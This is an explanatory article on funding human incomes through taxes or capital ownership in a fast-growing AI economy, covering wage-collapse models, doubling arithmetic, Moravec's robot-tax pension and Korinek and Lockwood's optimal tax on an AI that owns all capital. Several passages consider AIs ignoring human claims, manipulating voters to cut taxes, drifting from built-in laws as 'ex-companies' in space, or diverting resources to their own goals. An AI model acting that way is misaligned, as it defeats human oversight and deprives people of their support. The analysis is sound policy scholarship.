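# Could Taxes or Inherited Capital Support People in a Fast-Growing AI Economy, and Would AIs Let Them?

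## Where people's income comes from, and what yearly doubling would change

An AI economy is one in which AI systems and robots do nearly all productive work. None exists yet. Economists and AI researchers study the idea because output could grow many times faster than it does now, and human work could lose most of its market value at the same time. People would then need an income that did not depend on having a job.

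People today get income from wages, property and transfers. Property such as shares, land or buildings pays dividends, interest or rent. Transfers are money the state pays people without receiving work or goods in return, such as a state pension. The state must first tax wages, property or spending to pay for transfers, so they always depend on someone else's income. If wages disappear, people's income has to come from property, either directly or through taxes.

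Economists divide total income into the labour share, which goes to people for their work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of productive assets. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in their research survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define the labour share as the wage times the amount of labour, divided by output. In a competitive market, the wage equals labour's marginal product, which is the extra output that one more worker adds. The labour share and the growth rate of output per person both stayed roughly constant in industrial countries for about two centuries, but AI could change either one.

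The American labour share is already low by past standards. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which divides by business output instead, puts the share at 53.0 percent, the lowest since its series began in 1947.

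These figures are weaker evidence of trouble than they seem. The half that does not go to employees includes the earnings of the self-employed, the wear on equipment and some taxes, as well as profit. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls, if total income grows fast enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates from data on twelve industrialised countries that further automation would lower the labour share and raise average wages, though it might cut pay in some sectors. It would take something stronger than the automation seen so far to make wages collapse.

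### Why wages could collapse while output soars

Machines have always taken over some jobs and made the remaining jobs more valuable. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents an early model that includes both effects. In this model, human wages rise with the economy while computers do few jobs. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

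Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gives the simplest version of the mechanism. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task.) Barnett starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b

In the equation Y = A · L^a · K^b, Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b. Because a − 1 is negative, the wage falls as L grows. An AI that can do any job counts as an addition to L. Suppose a is 0.6 and copying AIs makes the workforce ten times as large, while A and K stay the same. Output rises about fourfold, but the wage falls to about 40 percent of its old level.

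AIs would also add capital and improve technology by building factories and doing research, and both would push wages up, perhaps for many years, as Barnett grants. Pessimism about wages in the long run rests on inputs that investment cannot multiply, such as land and energy, and on the claim that innovation must eventually run out. Even 1 percent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

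Below a certain wage, people cannot feed themselves. In an economy with only human workers, that wage acts as a floor, because starvation shrinks the workforce and pushes pay back up. If AIs can do the same work, the floor becomes the cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett accepts the common reply that, because of comparative advantage, even someone who is worse at everything gains by specialising and trading. But he points out that this guarantees only some gain, and the wage could still be too low to buy enough food. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

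Wages can also collapse without scarce land. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks of differing difficulty and assume that machines can do harder ones each year. As long as production needs some tasks that only people can do, and capital is plentiful, labour stays scarce and well paid. Once machines can do everything, which takes 20 years in the baseline case, a worker becomes interchangeable with a unit of capital and earns the same return. With the paper's chosen numbers, the wage works out at about 1.4 units of output at the start and falls to 0.5 in the collapse. It stays there while the economy grows by 18 percent a year, so the labour share shrinks towards zero.

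In the same model, wages can also rise forever if enough tasks remain too hard for machines. In a scenario with an early burst of automation followed by slow progress, wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, after capital has caught up with automation. A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, though it would need to reserve many such jobs to keep labour scarce.

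### What doubling means

Doubling time is the time output takes to double. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. Each doubling halves the share of output needed to cover a fixed cost, such as a basic pension for everyone at today's prices, which is why some proposals need only a very small tax.

Economic growth is now far below yearly doubling. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of investment in AI. That figure projects one quarter's growth over a whole year. Output rose 1.1 percent in the quarter itself, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), and the annual rate had been 2.2 percent in the quarter before. If the 4.3 percent rate lasted, output would double in a little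 over 16 years.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares widely differing forecasts of how AI will affect economic growth. At the low end, a scenario based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's work has AI adding a total of 1.25 percent to output over ten years. At the high end, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests growth of 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. The table converts some of the rates into doubling times.

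| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, third quarter of 2026, if it lasted | 4.3% | 16 to 17 years | about 165 years |
| Korinek and Suh, after full automation | 18% | about 4 years | about 40 years |
| Aschenbrenner's lower figure | 30% | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| Hanson, with machine intelligence | 45%, compounded continuously | 18 months | 15 years |
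| Yearly doubling | 100% | 1 year | 10 years |

### Machines that build machines, and the tasks that hold them back

The supply of workers now limits growth. A firm that keeps buying machines eventually lacks people to run them, and each new machine adds less to output. Trammell and Korinek show that when production needs both capital and labour in this way, accumulating capital alone cannot keep output per person growing. The case for very fast growth is that machines could replace the workers too, which would remove this limit. Some of the output would then become new machines, which would produce more output, and so on.

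In the simplest version the growth rate equals the fraction of output that goes into new machines, multiplied by what a machine produces in a year relative to its cost. Doubling every year therefore requires a machine to earn back its cost in a year if all output goes into new machines, or in six months if half does. (This ignores machines wearing out, which makes the requirement stricter.)

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, thinks machines could grow faster than that. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman compares a computer chip costing about $30,000 to a professional who earns $100 an hour. Shulman estimates that the chip's computing power is close to a human brain's, and the professional earns the price of the chip in 300 hours. The best solar panels already return the energy used to make them in less than a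 year. Some organisms grow even faster, with cyanobacteria able to double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. Shulman concludes that equipment for producing energy could eventually double in about a month, and that a transition of this general kind will more likely than not begin within 20 years.

The chip comparison uses today's wages for skilled work. Mass copying of AIs would lower those wages, so chips would take longer to recover their cost as the copies spread. Shulman raises a different problem, that factories built in a hurry must recover their cost sooner, but he says the gap between chip prices and wages is large enough to allow for this. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objects that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman replies that scarce food and long childhoods explain much of this, whereas a trained AI can be copied without being trained again.

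Hanson's model produces fast growth from milder assumptions. If the human population grows 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves 1 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years, its economy doubles every 16 years without machine intelligence and every 18 months with it. Growth could still start slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which predicts that robots will set off an "industrial explosion", notes that people would have to help build the first capable ones.

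Many economists doubt that growth would get this far, because production needs many different tasks and the slowest can hold back the rest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) traces this argument through work by Philippe Aghion, Charles Jones and others, who call the slowest tasks "weak links". It also cites a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

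In Korinek and Suh's formula, the limit on output depends heavily on the last few tasks that machines can't do. At their starting point, machines can do about 61 percent of tasks. If technology stayed at that level and the supply of machines became unlimited, output would rise by only about half. If machines could do 90 percent of tasks, the ceiling would be about 23 times the starting output, and at 99 percent it would be more than 2,300 times. Ten doublings would multiply output by about 1,000, so in this model they are possible only when automation is almost complete.

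So the dispute is largely about whether some essential tasks will still need people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) covers physical work, which could keep human labour in demand if some essential tasks stay too costly to automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research, where growth slows if people become the limiting factor. Shulman accepts that such bottlenecks explain why doubling the world's computing power has historically produced only about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, since computers could do only a small part of the economy's work. Shulman expects that fraction to rise as computers become able to do more kinds of tasks.

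### The heat limit

Even a fully automated economy would face a physical limit on growth. People now use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of energy, and Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year along with output, it would reach about 82,000 terawatts after 12 years and 164,000 after 13, which is more than all the sunlight Earth absorbs.

Nuclear power could supply more energy than sunlight does, but nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Shulman points out that with too many power plants, "eventually the oceans would boil". Well before that, after ten doublings, heat from non-solar sources would equal about a sixth of absorbed sunlight, enough by the basic physics of radiation to warm the planet by around 10 degrees Celsius. Solar panels cause less extra warming, since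 the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but they can't collect more energy than sunlight brings to Earth.

Output could grow faster than energy use, and industry could move off Earth. Shulman expects computing to move into space and send back information such as drug designs. He estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat as Earth does, enough for about 31 more doublings. Yearly doubling can therefore last a few decades at most, unless output comes to need almost no additional energy.

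### Tax the machines or own them

A thousandfold increase in output would be more than enough to support everyone. Writers on the subject propose two main ways for people to get a share of it.

One is to tax the machines, or the income from them, and pay the money out as transfers. Shulman observes that governments already spend a large part of output, as much as half in some countries. If output grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing the same share, even people with no job and no savings would be rich. Shulman adds that this would happen only if citizens had some political influence or the people in charge were willing to keep paying.

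The other way for people to get income is to own the machines. In Hanson's model, human income can rise rapidly while wages fall, if people keep a constant fraction of all capital. How much a person would have to own depends on the return it earns, and the kind of asset matters too. Shulman warns that old capital goods could lose value relative to natural resources, which become the scarce input once machines can make more machines.

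Taxes and income from inherited capital both depend on law. A property right is a claim that others enforce. A share in a company has value because its managers pay the dividend, and because a court will order them to if they refuse. Likewise, the state can collect a tax only while it can make people and companies pay. People now do most of this enforcement, as judges, police officers, accountants and tax inspectors, but in an AI economy machines would do these jobs too.

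If the AIs do what their owners and governments tell them, whether the rich will pay for everyone else remains a political question. If the AIs have goals of their own, the payments depend on them too. An indifferent AI, one whose goals give no weight to human welfare, could stop paying just because it had a better use for the money. Why would such AIs honour a tax bill or a share certificate held by someone who can neither do useful work for them nor force them to pay?

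## A pension for everyone from taxes on machine industries

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed an answer in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He predicted that robots would come to reason as well as people between 2030 and 2040, and that companies would then gradually stop needing staff.

Moravec worried that money would stop circulating. Service workers can buy food and goods because farm and factory workers spend some of their wages on services. Robots would not pay for haircuts or concerts, so once they ran the basic industries, money would pile up in the companies. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could buy. Shareholders would escape this, since a company can replace its workers but not its owners. Moravec thought everyone else would refuse to live by serving a hereditary class of shareholders and would vote for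 a different system.

Moravec's own proposal extends Social Security, the American state pension, which already moves income from workers to retired people. He expected general taxes to top it up when the baby boomers retired. Corporate taxes on robot industries could then supply more of the money each year. "We'll levy a tax on corporations", he told Wired in a 1995 interview recorded in Elon University's predictions database. The government could gradually lower the pension age towards birth, until the scheme supported most of the population.

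One advantage of the plan is that nobody has to predict how fast machines will improve. If robot industries bring in less tax than the government hoped, the pension age comes down more slowly.

### Why the robot companies would keep paying

Moravec expected tax to be a robot company's biggest expense, so he needed a way to make the companies accept it. Only humans would vote, so they would control tax law. He had few moral qualms about this arrangement, because engineers could build a robot to enjoy its position, whereas enslaving a person takes force and constant watching.

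The law would also be built into the companies' software. Moravec imagined a company's mind as a powerful module that reasons and plans, joined to a much simpler one that determines what the company wants. Voters could require the simpler module to contain all of company law, including human rights and competition rules, with weights for settling conflicts between them. A company built this way would not want to cheat on its taxes, but it might still find loopholes, so he allowed for a period of tuning.

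A company could still go rogue through accident or malice. Moravec's "police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against it, by refusing to deal with it or, if necessary, by force. Competition rules would also require any company that grew too large to split up.

The companies would also need human customers, but this gives people less power than it seems to. In Moravec's plan, most people get their money from the tax, so what the companies earn from them is largely money the companies have already paid in tax. A single company would suffer if people stopped buying from it, but the companies together would lose nothing by ending both the tax and the sales, and they would keep the goods. The plan therefore depends on the built-in laws and on people's ability to maintain them.

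That ability could weaken. Moravec predicted that companies competing for customers would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, as adults steer toddlers. Since these customers also vote, a company that could make them want a product could presumably also make them want lower corporate taxes, unless the built-in laws forbade it.

Even perfectly obedient companies could legally move. Moravec expected large countries to matter less and small "tribes" to tax the companies on their own land. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away and lose the revenue.

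Moravec also thought that companies could leave Earth. High taxes on large, dangerous plants, and the need for huge research projects, would push them to build on asteroids. A research division there would stay tied to Earth as long as it reported to a parent company. If the parent failed, the division would carry on alone as what he calls an "ex-company". Its built-in laws would rarely apply to the situations it met, and it would keep redesigning itself without human voters to direct the changes, so the laws would gradually lose their force.

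Moravec hoped that ex-companies would remain decent, because a long-lived trader benefits from a reputation for honesty. But ex-companies could keep a good reputation with one another without paying for pensions on Earth. He also expected the space economy to grow faster than Earth's, so the untaxed share of the total would keep rising. He suggested widening the police clauses to defend the planet, which might stop an attack but would not collect any tax.

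### The tax rate, year by year

The required tax rate is the cost of supporting people divided by the output that the state taxes. The world has 8.3 billion people, according to IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026). Paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost about $250 trillion. No tax could raise that today, since the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $126.3 trillion, or $222.8 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

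Suppose AI output starts at $10 trillion a year, about 8 percent of today's world output, and doubles every year while the population stays at 8.3 billion. The table shows the tax on AI output that would pay for the $30,000 pension. The last column shows what each person would get if the state instead took a constant 10 percent of AI output and shared it equally.

| Year | AI output per year | Tax needed to pay everyone $30,000 | Payment per person from a 10% tax |
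|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 trillion | 2,500% (impossible) | $120 |
| 5 | $320 trillion | 78% | $3,900 |
| 10 | $10,240 trillion | 2.4% | $123,000 |
| 15 | $328,000 trillion | 0.08% | $3.9 million |
| 20 | $10.5 million trillion | 0.0024% | $126 million |

By year 10 the tax is lower than most sales taxes. If the pension cost ten times more, or AI output started ten times lower, the tax would fall to each rate only a little over three years later. The growth rate matters far more. Output has to grow about a thousandfold before a 2.4 percent tax is enough. That takes 10 years if output doubles yearly, about 26 years at 30 percent growth and about 234 years at 3 percent.

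Until the fifth year, the pension would cost more than everything the AIs produce. Borrowing can't close the gap for the world as a whole, because lenders can't hand over food and houses that nobody has made yet. Most people would still have wages in those years, which would help a great deal. But if one person in ten had already lost their livelihood, supporting them would cost $25 trillion, or 62 percent of AI output in year 2 and 31 percent in year 3. Governments would have to tax human workers and older businesses as well.

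High taxes would also slow the growth that is supposed to make such high taxes unnecessary. Suppose that output doubles in a year if half of it goes into new machines. A 78 percent tax in year 5, all spent on people's living costs, would leave 22 percent for new machines, so output would grow by 44 percent that year instead of 100 percent. A government that waited until year 6 could pay the same pension with a 39 percent tax without slowing growth. But people without wages can't wait a year for food, so the first payments would probably have to be smaller and go only to those who needed them.

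The table also assumes that one authority taxes all AI output and pays people everywhere. But a few countries may hold most of the machines, and their voters would have to agree to support foreigners. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey the main proposals for sharing AI income and point out that owners could move their capital abroad unless governments cooperate. They add that it makes no difference to people in a country with little AI whether the income goes to foreign owners or to AIs that nobody controls.

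The lowest tax rates depend on taxing industry in space, where Moravec expected the tax to stop working. If AI output used as much energy per dollar as output does now, AI industry would need more energy by year 17 than all the sunlight Earth absorbs. By year 20, most of it would have to be off Earth, unless output had come to need far less energy per dollar.

### A fixed standard of living or a fixed share of output

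The required tax rate falls so far because the pension stays at $30,000 while output grows. In year 20, AI output would be more than $1 billion per person. Someone on $30,000 could live as many people in rich countries do now, but would receive only about 1/42,000 of average output per person. If the state promised a fixed share of output instead, the tax rate would never fall, and people's income would grow with the economy. If output doubles every year, a 10 percent tax would pay each person more than $30,000 a year from year 8.

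Governments now mix the two approaches, and when growth improves their budgets, much of the improvement comes from letting payments grow more slowly than the economy. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that if AI raised annual productivity growth in the United States by half a percentage point, after thirty years output would be 16 percent higher than in official projections and federal debt would be lower by 39 percent of GDP (gross domestic product, a country's yearly output). Lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of those 39 points, and higher tax revenue relative to GDP for only 2.

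Part of the saving comes from Social Security, which raises retirees' pensions in line with prices. Dynan and colleagues doubt voters would accept all these savings. Over the past six decades, Congress has kept spending on many smaller programmes roughly constant as a share of GDP, whatever the formal rules implied.

The American formula would have another problem in an AI economy because it ties each new retiree's starting pension to wages. New pensions therefore rise with productivity as long as wages do too. If wages collapsed while output soared, the formula would cut new pensions unless Congress changed it.

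Governments face the same choice over public services. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union, where taxes pay for most health care and education. In its main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 percent of tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services. If governments hold services at today's level, output rises by 14 percent and the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percent of output. If services grow with people's demand for them, output rises by 12 percent and the deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of output. Under existing taxes, services could grow by 7.3 percent without straining the budget, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent.

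These changes are small compared with yearly doubling, and the model keeps human workers in most jobs. Still, the result shows that growth alone does not make promised payments affordable if they grow with the economy.

Growiec and colleagues argue that a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work, would soon become irrelevant if it stayed at a fixed sum in a growing economy. They suggest tying it to total output or to the income from capital. They expect the owners of capital to lobby for slower increases. This lobbying might succeed without people noticing much in any given year, since a payment that grows by 50 percent feels generous even while output doubles.

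The cost of even a fixed standard of living may change. Machines could drive down the price of clothes, furniture or medicines, but they can't make more land on Earth, and the heat limit restricts energy use. AIs that want land and energy for their own purposes would bid against people for them. Growiec and colleagues name energy, land and minerals as likely causes of conflict if humans and AIs run separate economies on one planet.

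Scarce land and power could make the required tax much higher than the table shows. Suppose that in year 10, a third of the $30,000 pension goes on housing, food and energy whose prices depend on that land and power, and that those prices then double every year along with output. The tax needed for that third would stay permanently at about 0.8 percent of output. By year 20, the whole pension would require a tax more than 300 times the table's figure, though still under 1 percent. A person whose pension stayed at $30,000 would be in greater danger, because by then the housing, food and energy that once cost them $10,000 a year would cost about $10 million.

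An ordinary price index could greatly understate this, because cheap manufactured goods would pull the average down. The state could do better by promising a certain amount of housing and energy instead of a sum of money. It could also tax land, since the revenue would rise with land prices.

### Could tenfold output pay every American adult $150,000?

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give a more recent estimate of how large a pension like Moravec's could be. They call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate of the effect of full automation. If American tax revenue rose in proportion, they write, the government could repair Social Security's finances, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult more than $150,000 a year.

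The three run Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there, so they have an interest in readers finding the prospect attractive. The New Republic called Besiroglu's earlier assurances about a basic income "cavalier at best". However, the essay's arithmetic is easy to check.

Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about 11 percent of today's GDP, so paying $150,000 would cost about 138 percent, or about 14 percent of a GDP ten times larger. Federal taxes now raise roughly 17 percent of GDP. If they raised the same share of a GDP ten times larger, the government would collect 170 percent of today's GDP and have about 32 percent left after paying the pensions. It now spends about 18 percent on everything except Social Security, so it could afford the pensions if that other spending grew by no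 more than about three quarters while the economy grew tenfold.

The assumption that revenue rises in proportion is much weaker. Social Security gets most of its money from a tax on wages, and Barnett and colleagues expect wages to collapse. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that the tax systems of rich countries depend mainly on labour income, which may shrink just when people most need support. In the European model, too, automation raises tax receipts less than it raises output, because governments there tax labour more heavily than capital.

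Suppose a country taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and 60 percent of income goes to labour, so taxes raise 24 percent of output. If output grew tenfold and all income shifted to capital, taxes would raise 15 percent of output, and revenue would grow only about sixfold. If American federal revenue grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 106 percent of today's GDP, less than the pensions alone would cost.

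Congress could make up the difference by taxing capital more. A tax on capital that raised 17 percent of output would not be extreme by present standards, and the owners would still be far richer than they are now. So the claim is wrong about existing taxes, but it is reasonable to say a government could afford the pension if it changed them.

The timing is less certain. Output would grow tenfold in a little over three years if it doubled every year, in about 14 years at 18 percent annual growth, and in about 78 years at 3 percent. Dynan and colleagues consider four scenarios, and even the most dramatic adds only one percentage point to annual productivity growth.

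Barnett and colleagues' case also depends on voters getting their way on taxes. They note that public social spending in developed countries has risen over a century from less than 10 percent of GDP to between 15 and 35 percent, and they cite research that campaign money has only small effects on voters. If the rich controlled politics, they argue, progressive income taxes would not exist. This is good evidence about the past, when governments needed most of their citizens as workers and taxpayers. A government that drew all its revenue from a few AI companies would have more reason to listen to those companies.

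### How productive AI must become to pay for a basic income

Aran Nayebi's 2025 model considers the more modest goal of paying every American adult a universal basic income (UBI) of $12,000 a year. *An AI capability threshold for funding a UBI* summarises the model, which gives the level of AI productivity at which income from AI could fund these payments without new jobs for people or full automation.

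In the model, the economy consists of many tasks, and machines do a fixed 42 percent of them. The slowest tasks hold back the rest, as in the "weak links" argument. AI makes machines more productive at the tasks they already do, by a factor that Nayebi calls γ (gamma). The threshold, γ*, is the value at which the government's share of AI income equals the cost of the payment:

γ* = [ (B/Y) ÷ (Θ · (1 − c) · S) ]^σ

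B/Y is the cost of the payment as a share of output, about 0.11. Θ (theta) is the fraction of AI profits that reaches the government, which Nayebi puts at 0.145 for the United States. The letter c stands for the fraction of AI income spent on running the systems and keeping them safe, here 0.6. The exponent σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can replace another, and is 0.66.

S is the share of output that the machines earn at today's productivity. Nayebi builds it from the fraction of tasks they do (α), the general level of technology (A) and the ratio of capital to yearly output (κ):

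S = α^(1/σ) · (A · κ)^(1 − 1/σ)

With α at 0.42, A at 1.07 and κ at about 3.3, S is about 0.14. The threshold is then 5.6, so machines would have to be 5.6 times as productive as today's at the tasks they do. *An AI capability threshold for funding a UBI* gives a range of five to seven times, and says AI would reach the threshold around 2028 if its capability doubled every year, or around 2052 if it doubled every ten years. Nayebi describes the threshold as a worst case, because the model leaves out new kinds of work and any extra growth AI might cause.

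Raising the public share of profits from 14.5 percent to 33 percent lowers the threshold from 5.6 to 3.2. Nayebi compares this increase to the difference between American and Scandinavian taxation of company profits, and finds that raising the share above about half brings much smaller gains.

With these numbers, the government could not fund the pension even if AI earned every dollar in the economy. After costs, 40 cents of each dollar of AI income remain, and the government gets 14.5 percent of that, or 5.8 cents. It would therefore collect at most 5.8 percent of output, about half of the 11 percent it needs. At a productivity of 5.6, the formula implies that machines earn 190 percent of all income, which is impossible. With a public share of 33 percent, they would have to earn 83 percent, which is possible but would leave very little for human workers. Below a public share of 27.5 percent,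 no level of productivity is enough.

Enough economic growth would make the payment affordable. Nayebi holds the payment at 11 percent of output, but a payment fixed at $12,000 would cost only 1.1 percent of output if output rose tenfold. The government could then fund it with its present share of 5.8 cents of each dollar AI earns, provided that AI earned about a fifth of all income. A basic income at a fixed standard of living therefore needs either a much larger economy or a much larger public share, and making machines better at 42 percent of tasks does not guarantee that the economy will grow that much.

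Market structure determines how much profit there is to tax. Rent is what an investment earns above the normal return, the amount it must earn to attract money. Companies with few competitors can charge more and collect more rent. With a public share of 33 percent, Nayebi's threshold is 3.2 under full competition. It falls to 2.3 if three equal firms supply the market and a 1 percent price rise cuts demand by 1 percent. But prices would then be higher, so the same $12,000 would buy less. Nayebi presents this as a result about funding and does not recommend monopoly.

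A tax on profits could raise almost nothing if competition is strong. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), competition drives the net return on machines towards zero, so a robot tax or a corporate tax captures little of the value that AI creates. The lasting profit in the simulation comes from a mark-up that the owners of AI models charge, set at 25 percent for illustration. The paper also tests a 10 percent levy on the value AI produces in a country, which is harder to shift abroad than profit.

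Output could not double every year if machines earned almost nothing above their cost, so this problem would arise only later, when growth is slower. A profit tax could still fail during fast growth, because AI-run companies might reinvest most of their surplus and so show little taxable profit, as Brookings' *Future tax policy* describes. Tax rules already encourage this in a small way through write-offs for technology, which IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* criticizes as generous.

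The rates in the table apply to output, and would be much higher as taxes on profit. If taxable profit were 5 percent of output, the 2.4 percent rate in year 10 would take almost half of it, and the 78 percent rate in year 5 would require far more than all of it. A government could tax sales, energy or hardware instead. Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do every task, chips and robots will become the scarce input and nearly all income will come from them. AI software's share of income would shrink, so a tax on the use of AI models might raise money at first but would eventually bring in almost nothing.

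## How heavily to tax an AI that owns the capital: Korinek and Lockwood's model

A government that wants a share of AI income should change what it taxes as AIs take over more of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, describe two stages. They recommend shifting from taxing wages to taxing what people spend in stage 1, when AI replaces human workers but people still consume most of what the machines make. They recommend taxing capital itself in stage 2, when AIs control the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes.

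### From taxing wages to taxing spending

Wage taxes fail first. Korinek and Lockwood give a formula for the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output:

maximum = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. Suppose ε is 0.5, so a 1 percent cut in take-home pay reduces work by half a percent. When capital earns 40 percent of income, a wage tax can raise at most 46 percent of output. When capital earns 90 percent, the limit is under 10 percent of output, and reaching it would take a 95 percent tax on wages.

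A tax on spending applies whether the money came from wages, dividends or old savings. If shops add a 25 percent tax, people pay $125 for $100 of goods, so the tax takes a fifth of what they spend. It takes the same fifth if they wait ten years, so it gives them no reason to save less. A tax on investment income does discourage saving, because it reduces what savers earn. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a spending tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all present American taxes.

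Spending taxes could go much higher once wages disappeared, because they would no longer discourage people from working. In the model's extreme case, an almost unlimited spending tax, with the revenue shared equally, gives everyone the same consumption without discouraging investment. In practice, people would evade such a tax or make things at home instead of buying them. Korinek and Lockwood accept some taxation of ordinary investment returns if spending taxes cannot raise enough.

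### When AIs own the capital

Spending taxes stop working if most output never reaches human consumers, for example because AIs put their income into data centres and power stations. Korinek and Lockwood think this could happen if a few owners already consumed all they wanted and let their AIs reinvest the rest, or if AIs gathered resources for their own goals.

Their model takes the extreme case, in which one AI owns all the capital and people live entirely on tax revenue. Each year has four steps:

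1. The AI starts with capital K, and production turns it into A · K. This total includes the old capital that survives the year.
2. The AI spends d · K on its own goals. The government cannot tax this spending, and people gain nothing from it.
3. The government takes a fraction τ (tau) of what remains. People consume the revenue, so their consumption is c = τ(A − d)K.
4. The rest, (1 − τ)(A − d)K, becomes next year's capital.

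The AI discounts the future by a factor of γ (unrelated to Nayebi's γ), and its best plan is to spend the same fraction of its resources, 1 − γ, every year. Each unit of capital then leaves G = γA units for the government to tax, where G is the growth factor. If A is 2.2 and γ is 0.91, the AI spends 9 percent and G is about 2. Human consumption is τGK, and next year's capital is (1 − τ)GK.

### Why the best rate is about 4 percent

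Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the AI to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose the government leaves one more unit of capital with the AI this year, and next year collects that unit and whatever it has produced. People lose one unit now and gain G units a year later. If this would make them better off, the government should tax less now, and if it would make them worse off, the government should tax more. At the best tax rate, it would make them neither better nor worse off.

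People's own discount factor, β, is commonly put at about 0.96, so they give next year's consumption 96 percent of the weight of this year's. In the simplest version of the model, an extra unit is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Its value is therefore 1/c this year and 1/c′ next year, where c′ is next year's consumption. The gain and the loss are equal when

1/c = β · G · (1/c′), which means c′/c = βG.

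So consumption should grow by a factor of βG each year. Under a constant tax, consumption grows as fast as capital, by a factor of (1 − τ)G. Setting the two equal cancels G and leaves

τ = 1 − β.

The best tax is 4 percent if β is 0.96. It falls to 1 percent for a more patient society, with β at 0.99, and rises to 10 percent for a less patient one, with β at 0.9.

The 4 percent applies to the AI's whole stock of capital at the end of the year. Korinek and Lockwood call it a tax on capital income, but their A includes surviving capital as well as new output, so the tax is much heavier than a 4 percent income tax. If capital grows from 100 to 120 before tax, the government takes 4.8, or 24 percent of the year's gain. If capital grows only from 100 to 103, the government takes 4.12, more than the entire gain, so the stock shrinks.

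The best tax rate does not depend on how productive the AI is or what it wants, but the revenue it raises does. With A at 2 and a tax of 4 percent, human consumption grows about 450-fold in ten years if the AI is as patient as people are, with γ at 0.96. If γ is 0.6, the AI spends 40 percent of its resources every year, and human consumption grows only fourfold.

### Why faster growth can justify a higher tax

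G cancels only because the simple version sets σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution over time, at 1. This elasticity measures how readily people postpone consumption when the return on saving rises, and it also determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Korinek and Lockwood consider values below 1 more realistic. At 0.5, an extra unit of consumption is worth only a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

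In general, an extra unit is worth c^(−1/σ). The same comparison of gain and loss then says that consumption should grow by a factor of (βG)^σ, and the best tax becomes

τ = 1 − β^σ · G^(σ−1).

Faster growth means each unit left with the AI returns more later, which is a reason to tax less now. But it also means people will be much richer later and will value an extra unit less, which is a reason to tax more now. These effects cancel when σ is 1. When σ is below 1, the second effect is stronger, so the best tax rate rises with growth. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, where σ is 0.5 and G is 1.2, the best rate is 11 percent. If capital instead doubles in a year before tax, the same formula gives 31 percent.

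| Growth of capital in a year, before tax | Best tax on the stock, σ = 1 | As a share of the year's gain | Best tax on the stock, σ = 0.5 | As a share of the year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 84% | 4.4% | 92% |
| 20% | 4% | 24% | 11% | 63% |
| 100% | 4% | 8% | 31% | 61% |

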